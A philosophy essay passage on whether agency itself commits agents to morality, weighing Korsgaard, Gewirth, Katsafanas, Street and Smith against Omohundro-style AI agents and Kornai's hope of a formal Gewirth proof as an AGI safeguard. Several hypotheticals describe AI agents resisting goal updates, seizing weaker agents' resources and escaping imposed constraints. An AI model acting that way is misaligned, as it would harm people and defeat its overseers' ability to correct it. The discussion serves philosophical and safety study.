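Korsgaard herself illustrates that universal reasons do not have to be shared reasons. Suppose you and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you for it. If reasons are universal, I must agree that you have a reason to shoot me. I can accept this and conclude that I had better shoot first. She compares such private reasons to toothbrushes: "They are all pretty much alike, but we must each have our own." Alan Gewirth tries to overcome the same difficulty by starting from what every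 agent needs.

Korsgaard also concedes, in a passage quoted in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, that the argument from freedom leaves open what the law covers. If the law is to act on the desire of the moment, the agent is a wanton. If the law covers the agent's whole life, she is some sort of egoist. The law is the moral law only if it covers every rational being.

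Korsgaard's earlier work gives another argument for respecting others, which starts from the value of what we choose. Someone who orders a pizza takes it to be worth having. The pizza is good only because someone wants it, and satisfying that want is good only if it contributes to her happiness. Her happiness is good only if she has a good will. Korsgaard concludes that ends get their value from rational choice, and that anyone who values anything must therefore value the power of rational choice, or *humanity*, in herself and in others.

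"Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics" questions the last part of this argument. If the argument works, value comes from choosing *well*, not from the mere power to choose. The argument also leaves open what choosing well consists in. One could accept everything up to that point and still think that a good will obeys God, or obeys Emma Woodhouse, as Harriet does in Jane Austen's *Emma* when she lets Emma make her decisions.

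G. A. Cohen put a harder case to Korsgaard. She had argued that people's obligations come from their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a soldier. To violate the most important of these obligations, she held, is to lose one's identity. Cohen described a mafioso who sees no reason to relieve suffering or keep promises as such, but who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he is tempted to back out of some hideous job, he steels himself and does it, just as a decent person might steel himself to tell a painful truth. He follows his principles even when it is hard, so he is more than a heap of impulses.

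Korsgaard accepts that the mafioso has a real obligation of a kind, but she thinks he would give up his role if he reflected further. He would see that his code matters to him only because he is a human being who needs reasons to act, and that he must therefore value humanity. J. David Velleman has called her view "concessive". *Deep Reflection* replies that Velleman confuses his own account of agency with hers, and defends her as an orthodox Kantian who can explain immoral actions as the result of inadequate reflection.

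More reflection might not be enough, though. If the mafioso agrees that his own humanity gives his code its importance, consistency requires him to accept that his victim's humanity is equally important to the victim. Someone who thinks of reasons as private could accept that and carry on as before. Wrongdoing also doesn't always threaten people's sense of who they are. In a passage quoted by the blogger Downing, Cohen says that he could give nothing to distant dying people and still be himself, and might even reflect "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish".

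### Sharing reasons with oneself and with others

To close the gap, Korsgaard argues that reasons have to be public even within a single life. Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist Russian nobleman who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to grow more conservative with age, so he signs a contract to give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to do so even if he asks. According to Korsgaard, he treats his future reasons as obstacles and is therefore at war with himself. To be a single agent, he would have to share reasons with his future self. She argues that if reasons can be shared between different times of life, they can also be shared between people.

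Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains the appeal of Korsgaard's diagnosis of the nobleman. He relies on his wife to hold him to his plan, and if she can do that, it is hard to see why he can't do it himself. He should be asking now whether his future opinions will be justified, not just predicting them as he might predict someone else's.

Garnett replies that the nobleman could do this with private reasons. If he thinks that every nobleman has a reason to give land to his own peasants, he can judge his older self by that standard and regard keeping the land as a mistake, not just a change of taste. The reason still concerns only his own conduct towards his own peasants. Even a perfectly moral person might learn that she will one day lose her moral sense, and take precautions against her future self. So people can be divided over time without thinking of reasons as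 private, and private reasons need not divide them in the way that worries Korsgaard.

Korsgaard also appeals to how people decide things together. In her example, a teacher and a student are looking for a time to meet. The teacher suggests meeting straight after class, and the student answers that she has another class then. If the teacher treats this only as a fact about where the student is likely to be, he isn't deliberating with her, because deciding together requires each of them to let the other's reasons count.

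This is a convincing description of shared deliberation, but it doesn't show that an agent has to deliberate with everyone it meets. A con man also asks when his victim will be at home, but he isn't deliberating with him. Korsgaard argues similarly about truth. As Chappell explains it, she argues that nobody can decide whether to believe what is true by asking what it would be useful to believe, because he would first have to find out the truth about what is useful. She then says that there is "really no reason" to treat other people differently. But someone can, like a successful liar, need the truth in order to think at all without needing to tell it to others.

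Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, suspects that Korsgaard starts in the wrong place. Samuel worries that if our obligations to others come from our need to hold ourselves together, they will be like a promise you make to yourself to smile at strangers. If you then scowl at a stranger, you break a promise about them, but you owed the smile only to yourself. Samuel also cites Tarasenko-Struc's objection that, for Korsgaard, other people can obligate us only because we first give them the authority to do so.

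Samuel's alternative goes back to the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, who held that nobody is an agent alone. In Fichte's account, we become agents when someone else summons us to act, and so treats us as able to answer. On this view, agency requires *mutual recognition* from the beginning. Korsgaard also thinks that another person's call gives us reasons, but in her theory we are already agents when we hear it.

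If agency depends on recognition, the argument involves other people from the start. But that doesn't settle whose recognition an agent needs, or for how long. Someone who learned to speak from her parents can go on to lie to strangers, and a person who became an agent through being recognised might later refuse to recognise others. Even an agent who constantly needed recognition might get it from a small group, as a mafioso does from his family. Samuel doesn't claim to derive all of morality from agency in this way, and thinks it more promising to look at how recognition develops in actual forms of social life.

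### How anyone can act badly

If acting requires conforming to the moral law, it is unclear what we could blame a thief for. Korsgaard answers that bad actions are defective actions, so she has to explain how actions can be more or less defective. She takes her explanation from the comparison between souls and cities in Plato's *Republic*. On this account, a just person is completely unified. Other people's ruling principles are, from best to worst, honour, prudence, the satisfaction of whatever they happen to want, and a single obsession. All of these people have constitutions of a sort and so can act, but Korsgaard thinks that worse constitutions leave them less unified.

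Korsgaard's example of someone who does whatever he wants is Jeremy, a student who sits down to prepare for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look for it, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and in too much pain to study. Each new impulse keeps him from satisfying the one before.

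Jeremy has had a bad evening, but Garnett questions whether disunity is the trouble. Jeremy consistently follows his principle of acting on his strongest desire, but he lacks commitment to particular ends such as passing the exam. A tyrant has plenty of that commitment, yet Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy. And a just person could have spent the evening in much the same way if the book had been a rare present for his father and the friend someone he was in love with.

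Garnett thinks Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. In one sense, an agent is unified if it has some principle by which to choose. The argument about the heap of impulses supports at most this requirement. In a richer sense, a just person is more unified than a tyrant, but Korsgaard needs another argument to show that agents must have this kind of unity. The architect Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and that doesn't make it a defective house, even if houses have to be unified in some other sense.

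Pauer-Studer finds an inconsistency in how Korsgaard describes the autonomous will. To justify morality, Korsgaard identifies it with a will that follows the categorical imperative, but to explain wrongdoing, she says it can choose the wrong law. Korsgaard can answer part of this by separating the categorical imperative from the moral law, so that the tyrant follows the first and breaks the second. But the tyrant then meets the standard that the heap argument supports, so she has to rely on public reasons to show that he fails as an agent.

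In her recent paper, Korsgaard reports Kant's later view that all rational action, good or bad, follows a law that the agent chooses or at least allows. On her account, nobody could choose with full autonomy to put self-love before morality, so anyone who puts self-love first must be partly under outside influence.

A more everyday objection is that wicked people can be very effective. Chappell believes that people who are both highly effective and deeply wicked are rare, and points out that Vito Corleone and Shakespeare's Richard III are fictional. Chappell writes that Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon, while Himmler spent much of his time designing uniforms and medals. Two examples are weak evidence, and Chappell allows that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. Even if the pattern is real, it might have more to do with human beings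 than with agency. Chappell's example of the painter Gauguin is harder for Korsgaard's theory to explain. If Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, he may make his life more unified by doing something wrong.

### Where the chess robot could stop

Omohundro's robot makes itself the cause of victories at chess and takes effective means to them, so it meets the first two requirements. But it may never face the question behind the third, because although it can inspect its own code, it judges every proposal by its utility function and doesn't evaluate whether winning at chess is worth anything. Korsgaard thinks other animals act on instincts, which serve as their principles, so they nearly always know already what to do. She could say the same of the robot. It would then be an agent in the way a giraffe is, and her argument, which is addressed to beings who question their own desires,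 would not apply to it.

Suppose instead that the robot can ask the question and adopts winning at chess as its own principle. It applies the same principle every day, so it isn't a heap of impulses. It can accept that any robot with the same end in the same circumstances would have the same reasons. It can even endorse a law that every rational being should pursue its own final goal as effectively as possible.

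A robot built to win games can follow Korsgaard's argument up to the claim that reasons are public, and reject that claim. Suppose two such robots want the same processor, which would let the first win 300 more games and the second 500. The first agrees that the second has an excellent reason to take the processor, but uses the figure of 500 only to estimate how hard the second will fight. If the second is too weak to fight, the first takes the processor. If reasons were public, the second robot's need would also give the first a reason, and they would have to look for an arrangement both could act on, such as taking turns.

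Korsgaard could still reply that an agent that treats others' reasons as obstacles will eventually treat its own future reasons the same way, as the nobleman did. The robot resembles him, since it resists an update that would make it care about checkers. But if it keeps its goal, its future self will want what it wants now, and it can cooperate with that self without any principle of respect.

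## Gewirth's argument from what every agent needs to the rights of others

The chess robot could accept Korsgaard's argument up to her claim that reasons are public. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth starts instead from what an agent needs in order to act, which is also where the drives come from. He argues that an agent who thinks consistently about those needs must grant rights to everyone else.

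### What every purpose requires

Gewirth calls these needs freedom and well-being. In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) explains freedom as the ability to control one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, and well-being as the ability to act and to maintain and develop one's capacity to achieve purposes. Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender, gives examples in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* An agent needs life and mental equilibrium to act at all, and it needs things like accurate information and further education to act successfully. The details vary between agents. For example, people need air of a certain composition to stay alive, but agents with a different make-up might not.

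This list looks much like Omohundro's. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sees freedom and well-being as a subset of the basic drives. Kornai adds that Gewirth makes a stronger claim than Omohundro and Bostrom, because Gewirth thinks no agent can act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.

The stronger claim is plausible if it doesn't include a need to survive after acting. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade needs to be alive and able to move until he lands on it. So every agent has a reason to protect its agency for the time, possibly short, that it still has something left to do.

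### From a purpose to a principle

Each step of the argument is something that an agent supposedly has to accept from its own point of view, or else deny that it is an agent. Gewirth calls this the *dialectically necessary* method. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
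4. I must therefore claim a right to them.
5. The ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so every such agent has the same right.

"Good" in the second step means only that the agent wants to achieve the purpose. A burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense. "Right" means a *claim right*, which puts other people under a duty. If I have a claim right to my freedom, you ought not to interfere with it.

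Gewirth's conclusion is the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, which requires every agent to act "in accord with the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". The recipients are those the agent's actions affect, and the generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being. Beyleveld argues that they include rights to receive help as well as rights to non-interference. When rights conflict, the right that protects what an agent needs more in order to act takes priority, so nobody may pursue further education if someone else would die as a result.

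The last step is the easiest to accept. If holding a ticket is enough to get me into a theatre, it is enough to get you in too. Most of the dispute is about whether an agent has to take the fourth and fifth steps.

### "I need this" and "I have a right to this"

A chess player who needs her queen will try to stop her opponent from taking it, but she doesn't think he ought to leave it alone. She would take it if she were in his position. Someone who needs freedom and well-being could likewise resist anyone who threatened them without thinking that others had a duty not to interfere.

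Gewirth argued that agents must be opposed to interference with what they need in order to act, and that they must therefore think they have a right against it. Critics including Kai Nielsen replied that this confuses a "must" that expresses no norm with an "ought". Beyleveld denies the confusion, and his own version starts from a norm, the hypothetical imperative. An agent can usually escape its demands by giving up the relevant purpose. But she needs freedom and well-being for all her purposes, so giving up any one purpose doesn't release her. She therefore ought to defend her freedom and well-being from interference.

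That is a real "ought", but it applies only to what Agnes does. Both chess players ought to defend their queens, and it doesn't follow that either ought to spare the other's. A defender could point out that chess players have agreed to play and can lose only a game, while nobody agrees to lose all power to act. That difference explains why Agnes should fight much harder for her freedom than for her queen, but not why anyone else should let her stay free.

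Beyleveld introduces a second agent, Brian, and distinguishes two ways of generalising from Agnes. If her commitments are *distributively* universal, Agnes must accept that she ought to defend her agency, and Brian must accept that he ought to defend his. If they are *collectively* universal, Agnes must also treat Brian's commitment as binding on her, so she ought to defend his agency as well. Beyleveld says the argument needs collective universality, which he thinks holds if Agnes must accept that her being an agent entails that Brian ought to support her.

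The philosopher Andrew Chitty objects that Agnes claims her rights on prudential grounds, which are grounds for her because the agency at stake is hers, and which don't commit her to granting rights to Brian. Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, reply that prudence matters here only because every agent has to reason about means and ends. They argue that logic takes priority over prudence, so Agnes must grant the rights to others whether or not doing so is prudent.

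But logic requires this only if Agnes has claimed that Brian ought to hold back because she is an agent. If she says only that she will defend her agency because it is hers, she can consistently add that Brian has the same ground for defending his. Prudence doesn't require her to claim more either, since she can pay Brian to leave her alone, threaten him, or build a wall.

Bauhn tries to strengthen the argument by examining prudence more closely. A prudent agent knows that she may have different purposes in the future, so she protects what she would need for any purpose, not just what she needs to climb the Matterhorn. Bauhn argues that she therefore comes to see herself as a *generic agent*, someone who wants to succeed in her actions in general, and that a generic agent who reasons consistently must recognise the rights of all agents. Bernard Williams objected to this kind of abstraction,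 writing that "there is no way of being a rational agent and no more". Gewirth answered that he takes people as they are and merely concentrates on the features they share.

Gewirth's answer seems fair, but Agnes's future purposes give her a reason to protect only her own future agency. Brian's agency matters to her if he can help or hinder her, and Bauhn accepts that this kind of interest might just as well lead her to manipulate or coerce him. Bauhn's starting point also fits Omohundro's agents less well than it fits people, because these agents try to keep their final goals and so need to prepare only for changes in the means of achieving them.

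Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, admits that Gewirth's full argument has met with "widespread scepticism", and offers another argument for people who already believe that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He says that if the first stage of Gewirth's argument is sound, these people must interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle or give up that belief. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that has only the instrumental drives, because such an agent doesn't hold the belief.

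### What the computer proof established

Nielsen, quoted by Kornai, thought that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the remaining task was to find out where. Any error is hard to find by reading, because Gewirth's full argument takes up 380 pages. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) therefore translated the argument into a formal language for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line.

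They proved two theorems. The weaker one is that every agent can truly say, from its own standpoint, "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being." The stronger one, which they added in April 2019, is that from every agent's standpoint, *every* agent has that right. A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

The proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, uses nine axioms in addition to the rules of the underlying logic. Three of them state Gewirth's familiar premises, that agents regard their purposes as good, that they regard what they need for a good purpose as good too, and that they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. The other six are as follows:

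- Being an agent is an essential property of anything that has it, so whoever counts as an agent from its own standpoint also counts as one from everyone else's.
- It is possible for any agent to have freedom and well-being.
- It is also possible for any agent to lack them.
- If something is possible and is necessarily good for some agent, then, given that it is, it ought to be the case. "Necessarily" here means roughly "by definition".
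- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible in the circumstances.

The file defines a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having it. Freedom and well-being are necessary goods for Agnes, so she ought to have them. They therefore ought to be possible for her, so nobody ought to interfere with them. By definition, she then has a right to them.

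In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth. They report that the work uncovered premises Gewirth had not considered, including the axiom that turns necessary goods into obligations. According to a related paper, *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the issues that the software helped to find and fix were minor.

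The axiom about necessary goods contains the step that critics reject. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation instrumental, and say that this was the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work. But the "ought" in their formal language isn't tied to a particular agent. The axiom therefore implies that Agnes's freedom ought to obtain, rather than that she ought to secure it, and it implies the same about every other agent's freedom, whoever is speaking. They stress that the move from "I" to everyone is purely logical. That is correct given the axioms, but the egoist would reject this one.

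The axiom about interference is odd in a different way. It implies that if an incurable illness makes it impossible for someone to be well, somebody is interfering with her.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program called Nitpick to check that the axioms are consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Nitpick found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms are true. This shows that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are actually true or that every agent must accept them.

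### A mathematical leash for machines

Kornai had asked for a formal proof of this kind in 2014, as a way to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. He calculated how reliable such a machine would have to be to add no more risk than nature already poses. He assumed that mass extinctions happen about once in 10⁸ years, and that the fastest processor physics allows could perform 10⁵⁶ operations a year. The machine would therefore have to make no more than one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations. No physical safeguard comes close, since the best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits. Kornai concluded that only mathematics could guarantee such reliability.

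He points out that no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever its utility function. He hopes Gewirth's principle could constrain machines in a similar way. If the argument has no errors, he writes, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine that can understand it. He doesn't expect the principle to cover everything people value, but he thinks something close to "first, do no harm" would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

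But a machine that rejects Gewirth's principle can still act against it, for example by cutting off a city's electricity, whereas rejecting the theorem about circles wouldn't let it square one. Kornai accepts that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild", and that people put up with it whenever they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. He also worries that machines might not recognise humans as agents. They could treat anything that behaves like an agent as one, to be safe, but he has no proof that they must.

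Kornai suggests that competition between machines could enforce the principle. He hopes for a second theorem showing that no system of deduction can prove more than its rivals unless it can also prove Gewirth's argument. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage, and could restrain any Attila the Hun who could not follow the reasoning. Kornai describes these ideas as speculative. He also wants a derivation that needs no further axioms, but the Isabelle proof needs nine.

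Even the second theorem would be about what machines can prove, not what they do. A machine could prove that Gewirth's principle follows from the nine axioms without accepting the principle or acting on it, just as an atheist can agree that a theologian's conclusion follows from its premises without believing it.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, make the claim about selection more directly. They argue that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as machines evolve, but that its rationality "can only increase", because more rational machines would have a significant advantage. On their account, beings that can copy and restart themselves would have little use for human ideas about the sanctity of life, and any evolving agent gets better at escaping constraints imposed by others. If ethics depended on rationality instead, safety would improve along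 with ability, which they call a "safety dividend". They propose developing systems in a sandbox where the systems can only prove theorems, starting with simple formulas and working up to moral reasoning.

### Which rationality selection rewards

The argument of Kornai and colleagues works only if "rationality" means the same thing throughout. If more rational machines outgrow others, it is because they are better at predicting, planning and getting what they want. For Gewirth, an agent is also irrational if it claims rights for itself and denies them to others. A machine could excel at predicting, planning and getting what it wants without caring whether it is consistent about rights. The agent that seized its weakened neighbour's goods was like this. If goods help a lineage to grow, an agent that kept trading out of respect for rights would have given up an advantage.

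Some kinds of consistency help an agent achieve its goals. An engineer who believes both that a bridge will hold and that it won't is likely to send a lorry over a bridge that collapses, and Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences wastes her money on fares. Selection would plausibly remove such faults. But inconsistency about rights needn't spoil any plan, and an agent can remove it either by granting the rights to everyone or by no longer claiming them for itself. A strong agent loses very little by giving up the claim, because it can go on defending itself as before.

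Kornai and colleagues could reply that agents known to respect rights would find more partners. But then the advantage would come from cooperation, which would favour respect for useful partners more than respect for the powerless. Kornai and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment from the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which selection favours a man who violates a woman's freedom. One couple lives on each of two desert islands. On the first, the woman doesn't want to have sex and the man respects her wishes, so they have no descendants. On the second, the man rapes the woman, and their descendants fill the island.

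They present the case as part of the wider problem of whether a machine's principles should control its utility function or the other way round, and they plan to compare designs by experiment. If the designers put the principle in control, a later variant might follow it only when it lost nothing by doing so. It could prove all the same theorems, and it would also take whatever its more principled rivals left alone.

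## Constitutive aims other than Kant's: power, coherence and mutual help

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive something close to Kant's morality from what it is to act. Other philosophers ask the same question and reach different conclusions. According to *The Magic of Constitutivism*, constitutivists agree that an account of reasons can be derived from premises about action and agency, but disagree about which features of agency to start from and whether the result will be Kant's ethics, a theory of pleasure or a theory of satisfied desires. So even if agency has a constitutive aim, it still has to be shown what that aim is. Paul Katsafanas thinks that action aims at power. Sharon Street thinks that agency commits people to coherence among their values but leaves open what they value. Michael Smith argues that an ideal agent would want to help others and not to interfere with them.

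### Power as the overcoming of resistance

Katsafanas defends his view in a 2013 book inspired by Friedrich Nietzsche. On this view, as Robertson (2017) describes it in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, action has two constitutive aims. One is *agential activity*, which concerns how far an action is the agent's own doing. A person is active to the degree that she approves of what she does and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. Suppose a man gives to charity and thinks he does it out of kindness. If he would stop approving on learning that he wanted to outshine his brother, he is less active than a donor who would still approve after learning the same thing about himself.

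The other aim is power, by which Katsafanas means encountering and overcoming resistance. His argument relies on Nietzsche's notion of a drive, which is not Omohundro's. In Omohundro's sense, a capable planner has a drive to stay switched on because most of its goals require it. A Nietzschean drive is a part of someone's psychology that disposes her to a certain kind of activity. A composer with a creative drive doesn't lose it when she finishes a symphony, because the drive is towards composing, and the symphony was only an occasion for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

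1. Drives aim at activity, and particular goals serve as occasions for it.
2. The activity goes on only while there is something left to overcome, so actions that come from drives aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.
3. All human actions come from drives.
4. So all human actions aim at power.

Katsafanas calls the will to power "a description of the form that all drive-motivated actions take", rather than a separate drive like hunger or creativity. Power in his sense is also different from a stock of resources. A mountaineer has it while she struggles up a difficult face, but she would have none if a helicopter took her to the summit. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would skip the struggle if an easier route achieved its goal.

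Huddleston, in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, distinguishes power in Katsafanas's sense from two other things people call power. One is the capacity to achieve one's goals, which is much closer to what money and processors would give Omohundro's robot. The other, which he calls dominance, is the feeling of success when one has actually succeeded. He also mentions an omnipotent being that gets whatever it wishes for without effort. It would have no power by Katsafanas's definition, because it never meets resistance.

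Katsafanas claims that people seek resistance of a kind that belongs to what they are doing, not every possible difficulty. Nobody cuts off a limb to make everyday tasks more challenging. But even this claim seems false of many ordinary actions, which aim at as little resistance as possible. Huddleston is very short-sighted, and he leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he won't have to hunt for them. He doesn't hope to find the coffee machine broken either. He does aim at resistance in other actions, as when he turns it up on a rowing machine later in the day or looks for a squash partner he can't easily beat.

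Katsafanas has two replies. The first is that even someone watching a sitcom on the couch has to pay attention, hold himself up and resist the desire to do something else. In a review that shares the title of Katsafanas's book, *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Silk imagines a viewer who lies with his head at the perfect angle and is happy to let his eyes close. In any case, meeting resistance is different from aiming at it. A pilot may have to fly through clouds to reach an airport, but she isn't aiming at the clouds.

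His second reply is that small actions belong to larger ones. Moving a pen across a page may not be challenging, but it is part of writing a paper, which is challenging. Silk answers that this makes the thesis too easy to prove. Everyone seeks some challenges in life, and everything a person does is part of living that life, so every action would aim at power. By the same reasoning, every action would aim at rest, since everyone seeks some rest too.

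Katsafanas also cites evidence that people are most satisfied by challenges that are neither too easy nor beyond them. This doesn't show what all human actions aim at, let alone what any agent's actions must aim at. Huddleston suggests that behaviour counts as action if it aims at a goal that guides the agent and that the agent somehow represents. A chess program that always chose the quickest checkmate might meet this condition, and it would be aiming at less resistance, not more. Katsafanas could deny that the program acts, but he would then need a reason to think that action requires more than Huddleston says.

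Luck poses a problem for the other aim, agential activity. Suppose a mugger shoots at a man and misses, but the bullet bounces off a wall and hits him. The mugger may approve of the result no matter how much he learns about his own motives, even though he hardly controlled the hit. Katsafanas could answer that only the shooting was the mugger's action and that the ricochet was a later event.

If people do aim at power, it matters how much of it they are committed to seeking. Katsafanas argues that anyone who acts aims to approve of the action in full knowledge of its causes. He thinks the will to power is always among those causes, so she must approve of it too. He adds that if she approves of an aim, she can't justifiably decline to pursue it as far as possible. Silk doubts the last two steps. A person can approve of something she did out of resentment and still reject the resentment, and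 she can want to make money without wanting to make as much as possible.

Katsafanas's theory leaves it unclear whether people should value survival. Katsafanas says that people should give up any value that conflicts with power, but that their other values can outweigh power in a particular case. Silk tests this on someone who could put her hand in a fire. Suppose power gives her a reason to do it, and valuing self-preservation gives her a stronger reason not to. The two values then conflict, so she should give up valuing self-preservation, which leaves nothing to outweigh power. Silk suggests changing the theory so that people should reject a value only if it conflicts with power in a wide enough range of situations.

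Nothing in the aim of power protects other people. Silk cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's character JoJo, who wholeheartedly shares the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Oppressing people involves plenty of resistance, so JoJo's values seem compatible with seeking power. Katsafanas can say that most people value human life and so have stronger reasons not to oppress anyone, but JoJo doesn't value it. Still, someone who sought resistance would treat others differently from someone who sought resources. The agent that seized its neighbour's goods did so because the neighbour had grown weak. An agent that wanted a challenge would find such a neighbour a poor target and might prefer a strong one, much as Huddleston prefers a good squash partner.

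### Coherence without any particular values

Street calls her view Humean constructivism, after David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot determine what anyone should want. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. Having values does commit a person to Kant's hypothetical imperative, which requires taking the necessary means to one's ends. A man who intends to spend the weekend at the sea has to catch the only bus there or give up the plan, but nothing commits him to liking the sea.

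Street defends this view mostly by arguing that attempts to derive moral values from agency fail, which leaves only coherence. Korsgaard claims that every agent must value humanity, and Street asks what kind of "must" this is. If it refers to a reason that exists whatever anyone thinks, then Korsgaard has assumed the sort of independent moral fact that constructivists want to do without. If it only explains what an agent is, as "a parent must have a child" explains what a parent is, then it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A woman without children isn't failing to do something parents ought to do, because she isn't a parent.

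The test case is an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who values torture without any inconsistency. Street mentions him in a passage quoted in *Moral Lottery* (2011), along with an equally coherent grass-counter and hand-clasper. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) compares what different theories imply about him. Kantians think he could not exist, while Humeans think he could, and that he could then have a reason to torture people. Realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but think he would be wrong to act on his values. Bostrom's sand-counter could be a related example to the grass-counter.

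Ronald Dworkin regarded this as a decisive objection to views like Street's. He thought that torture is wrong always and everywhere, and that only realism can support that conviction. A Humean can reply that if Caligula has a reason to torture people, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to let him. People who care about his victims have excellent reasons to lock him up. But the Humean can't tell Caligula that he is making a mistake, which Dworkin wanted to be able to do.

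Street thinks that realists are no better off. If there are independent truths about value, then Caligula and the grass-counter have missed them despite being perfectly coherent, and the rest of us have probably missed them too. She compares this to a lottery, in which any given ticket will very likely lose. "Moral Lottery" replies that a lottery is set up to give every ticket the same chance, and that nobody has shown that every possible system of values is equally likely to be true. If the reply succeeds, realists can still believe that Caligula is wrong, but they haven't given him a reason he could find by thinking about what he values.

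Kantians can raise another objection to Street. She accepts that agents ought to take the means to their ends. If Gewirth is right that every end requires freedom and well-being, then some instrumental reasons are also categorical. It seems Street must then either accept such reasons, and so concede the Kantians' point, or reject the principle about means and ends. Her own theory depends on that principle, so rejecting it would make her a sceptic about reasons altogether.

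The argument shows that a reason can be instrumental and still hold for every agent. But like Gewirth's, it gives Caligula a reason to protect only his own life and freedom, and only while he has something left to do. To show that he ought to protect his victims' life and freedom too, Kantians need a further step, such as Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public. Street can therefore accept that all agents share certain needs and remain a Humean about everything else. She would be accepting something close to instrumental convergence, which doesn't require agents to be kind.

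### Help for one's later self and for others

*A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith, 2013) also starts from Hume's account of action, on which people act when a final desire, together with a belief about how to realise it, moves them in the right way. Smith then borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of things come with a standard for judging their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals things without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks that "agent" is a kind with such a standard, and that a good agent is good at finding out what its world is like and at realising its final desires in it. What is good relative to a particular agent is then whatever it would want if it were ideal.

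This still allows for an ideal torturer, so Smith has to show that ideal agents share some final desires. He begins with a conflict between knowing the truth and getting what one wants. Suppose a novelist has a final desire to believe that her new book is good. To be ideal at realising her desires, she would have to believe it even if the book is terrible. To be ideal at knowing the world, she would have to believe it only if it is true. Smith argues that an ideal agent would be free of this conflict because she would have certain further desires, which override her more personal ones. He extends them in four stages:

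1. She wants not to interfere with her own present ability to know the world.
2. She wants not to interfere with that ability later, and wants to make sure that she still has it.
3. She wants the same for her ability to realise her desires, now and later.
4. She wants the same for everyone else's abilities.

Most people never have a final desire to believe something regardless of the evidence, but Smith thinks that an ideal agent must be able to cope with having one. A Humean could reply that the conflict is real and that agents are scored separately on knowledge and on getting what they want. Smith answers that if an additional desire would make an ideal agent's mind more coherent, we should suppose that ideal agents have it. This is a reasonable case for the first stage, since a mind that works against itself looks defective.

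To justify the second stage, Smith compares someone who wants to believe something now, whatever the evidence, with someone who wants to believe it later on the same terms. He thinks they fall equally short of the ideal, because an ideal agent would also do what she can to remain ideal. He then says it would be "ad hoc" to confine her concern to herself. This argument has some force. She can't act or think for her later self, who may have different desires and whose successes lie in the future. If she has to care about that person's abilities anyway, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't care about a neighbour's.

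But Smith's own examples suggest an answer. A toaster that will fall apart tomorrow is a worse toaster, but a toaster is no worse for failing to help the one next door. A good burglar stays fit for his next job and doesn't have to help other burglars. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives the parasite as another such kind, and a parasite does well at its host's expense. In each case the standard covers one individual over time but not other individuals. This limit is not ad hoc, because the later toaster is the same toaster as the earlier one.

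The original conflict doesn't extend to other people either. If the novelist wants a rival to believe, falsely, that his own book is terrible, she can know the truth and still get what she wants. Smith could reply that the same is true at the second stage, since a novelist who arranges for a hypnotist to convince her next year that her book is good has a perfectly coherent mind today. That reply is fair, but it counts against the second stage as much as it supports the fourth. A critic who wants to keep the second stage can say that the novelist is damaging the agent whose quality is being judged. Smith would need to show that the boundary between people matters no more than the boundary between times, which is hard to do without assuming that an ideal agent would be impartial. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends him against the charge that his argument depends on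 indefensible premises.

The boundary is less clear for software. If a program makes two copies of itself and then shuts down, each copy has the same claim to be its later self, and it would be arbitrary to help one and sabotage the other. This argument would extend an ideal program's concern to its copies, but not to strangers.

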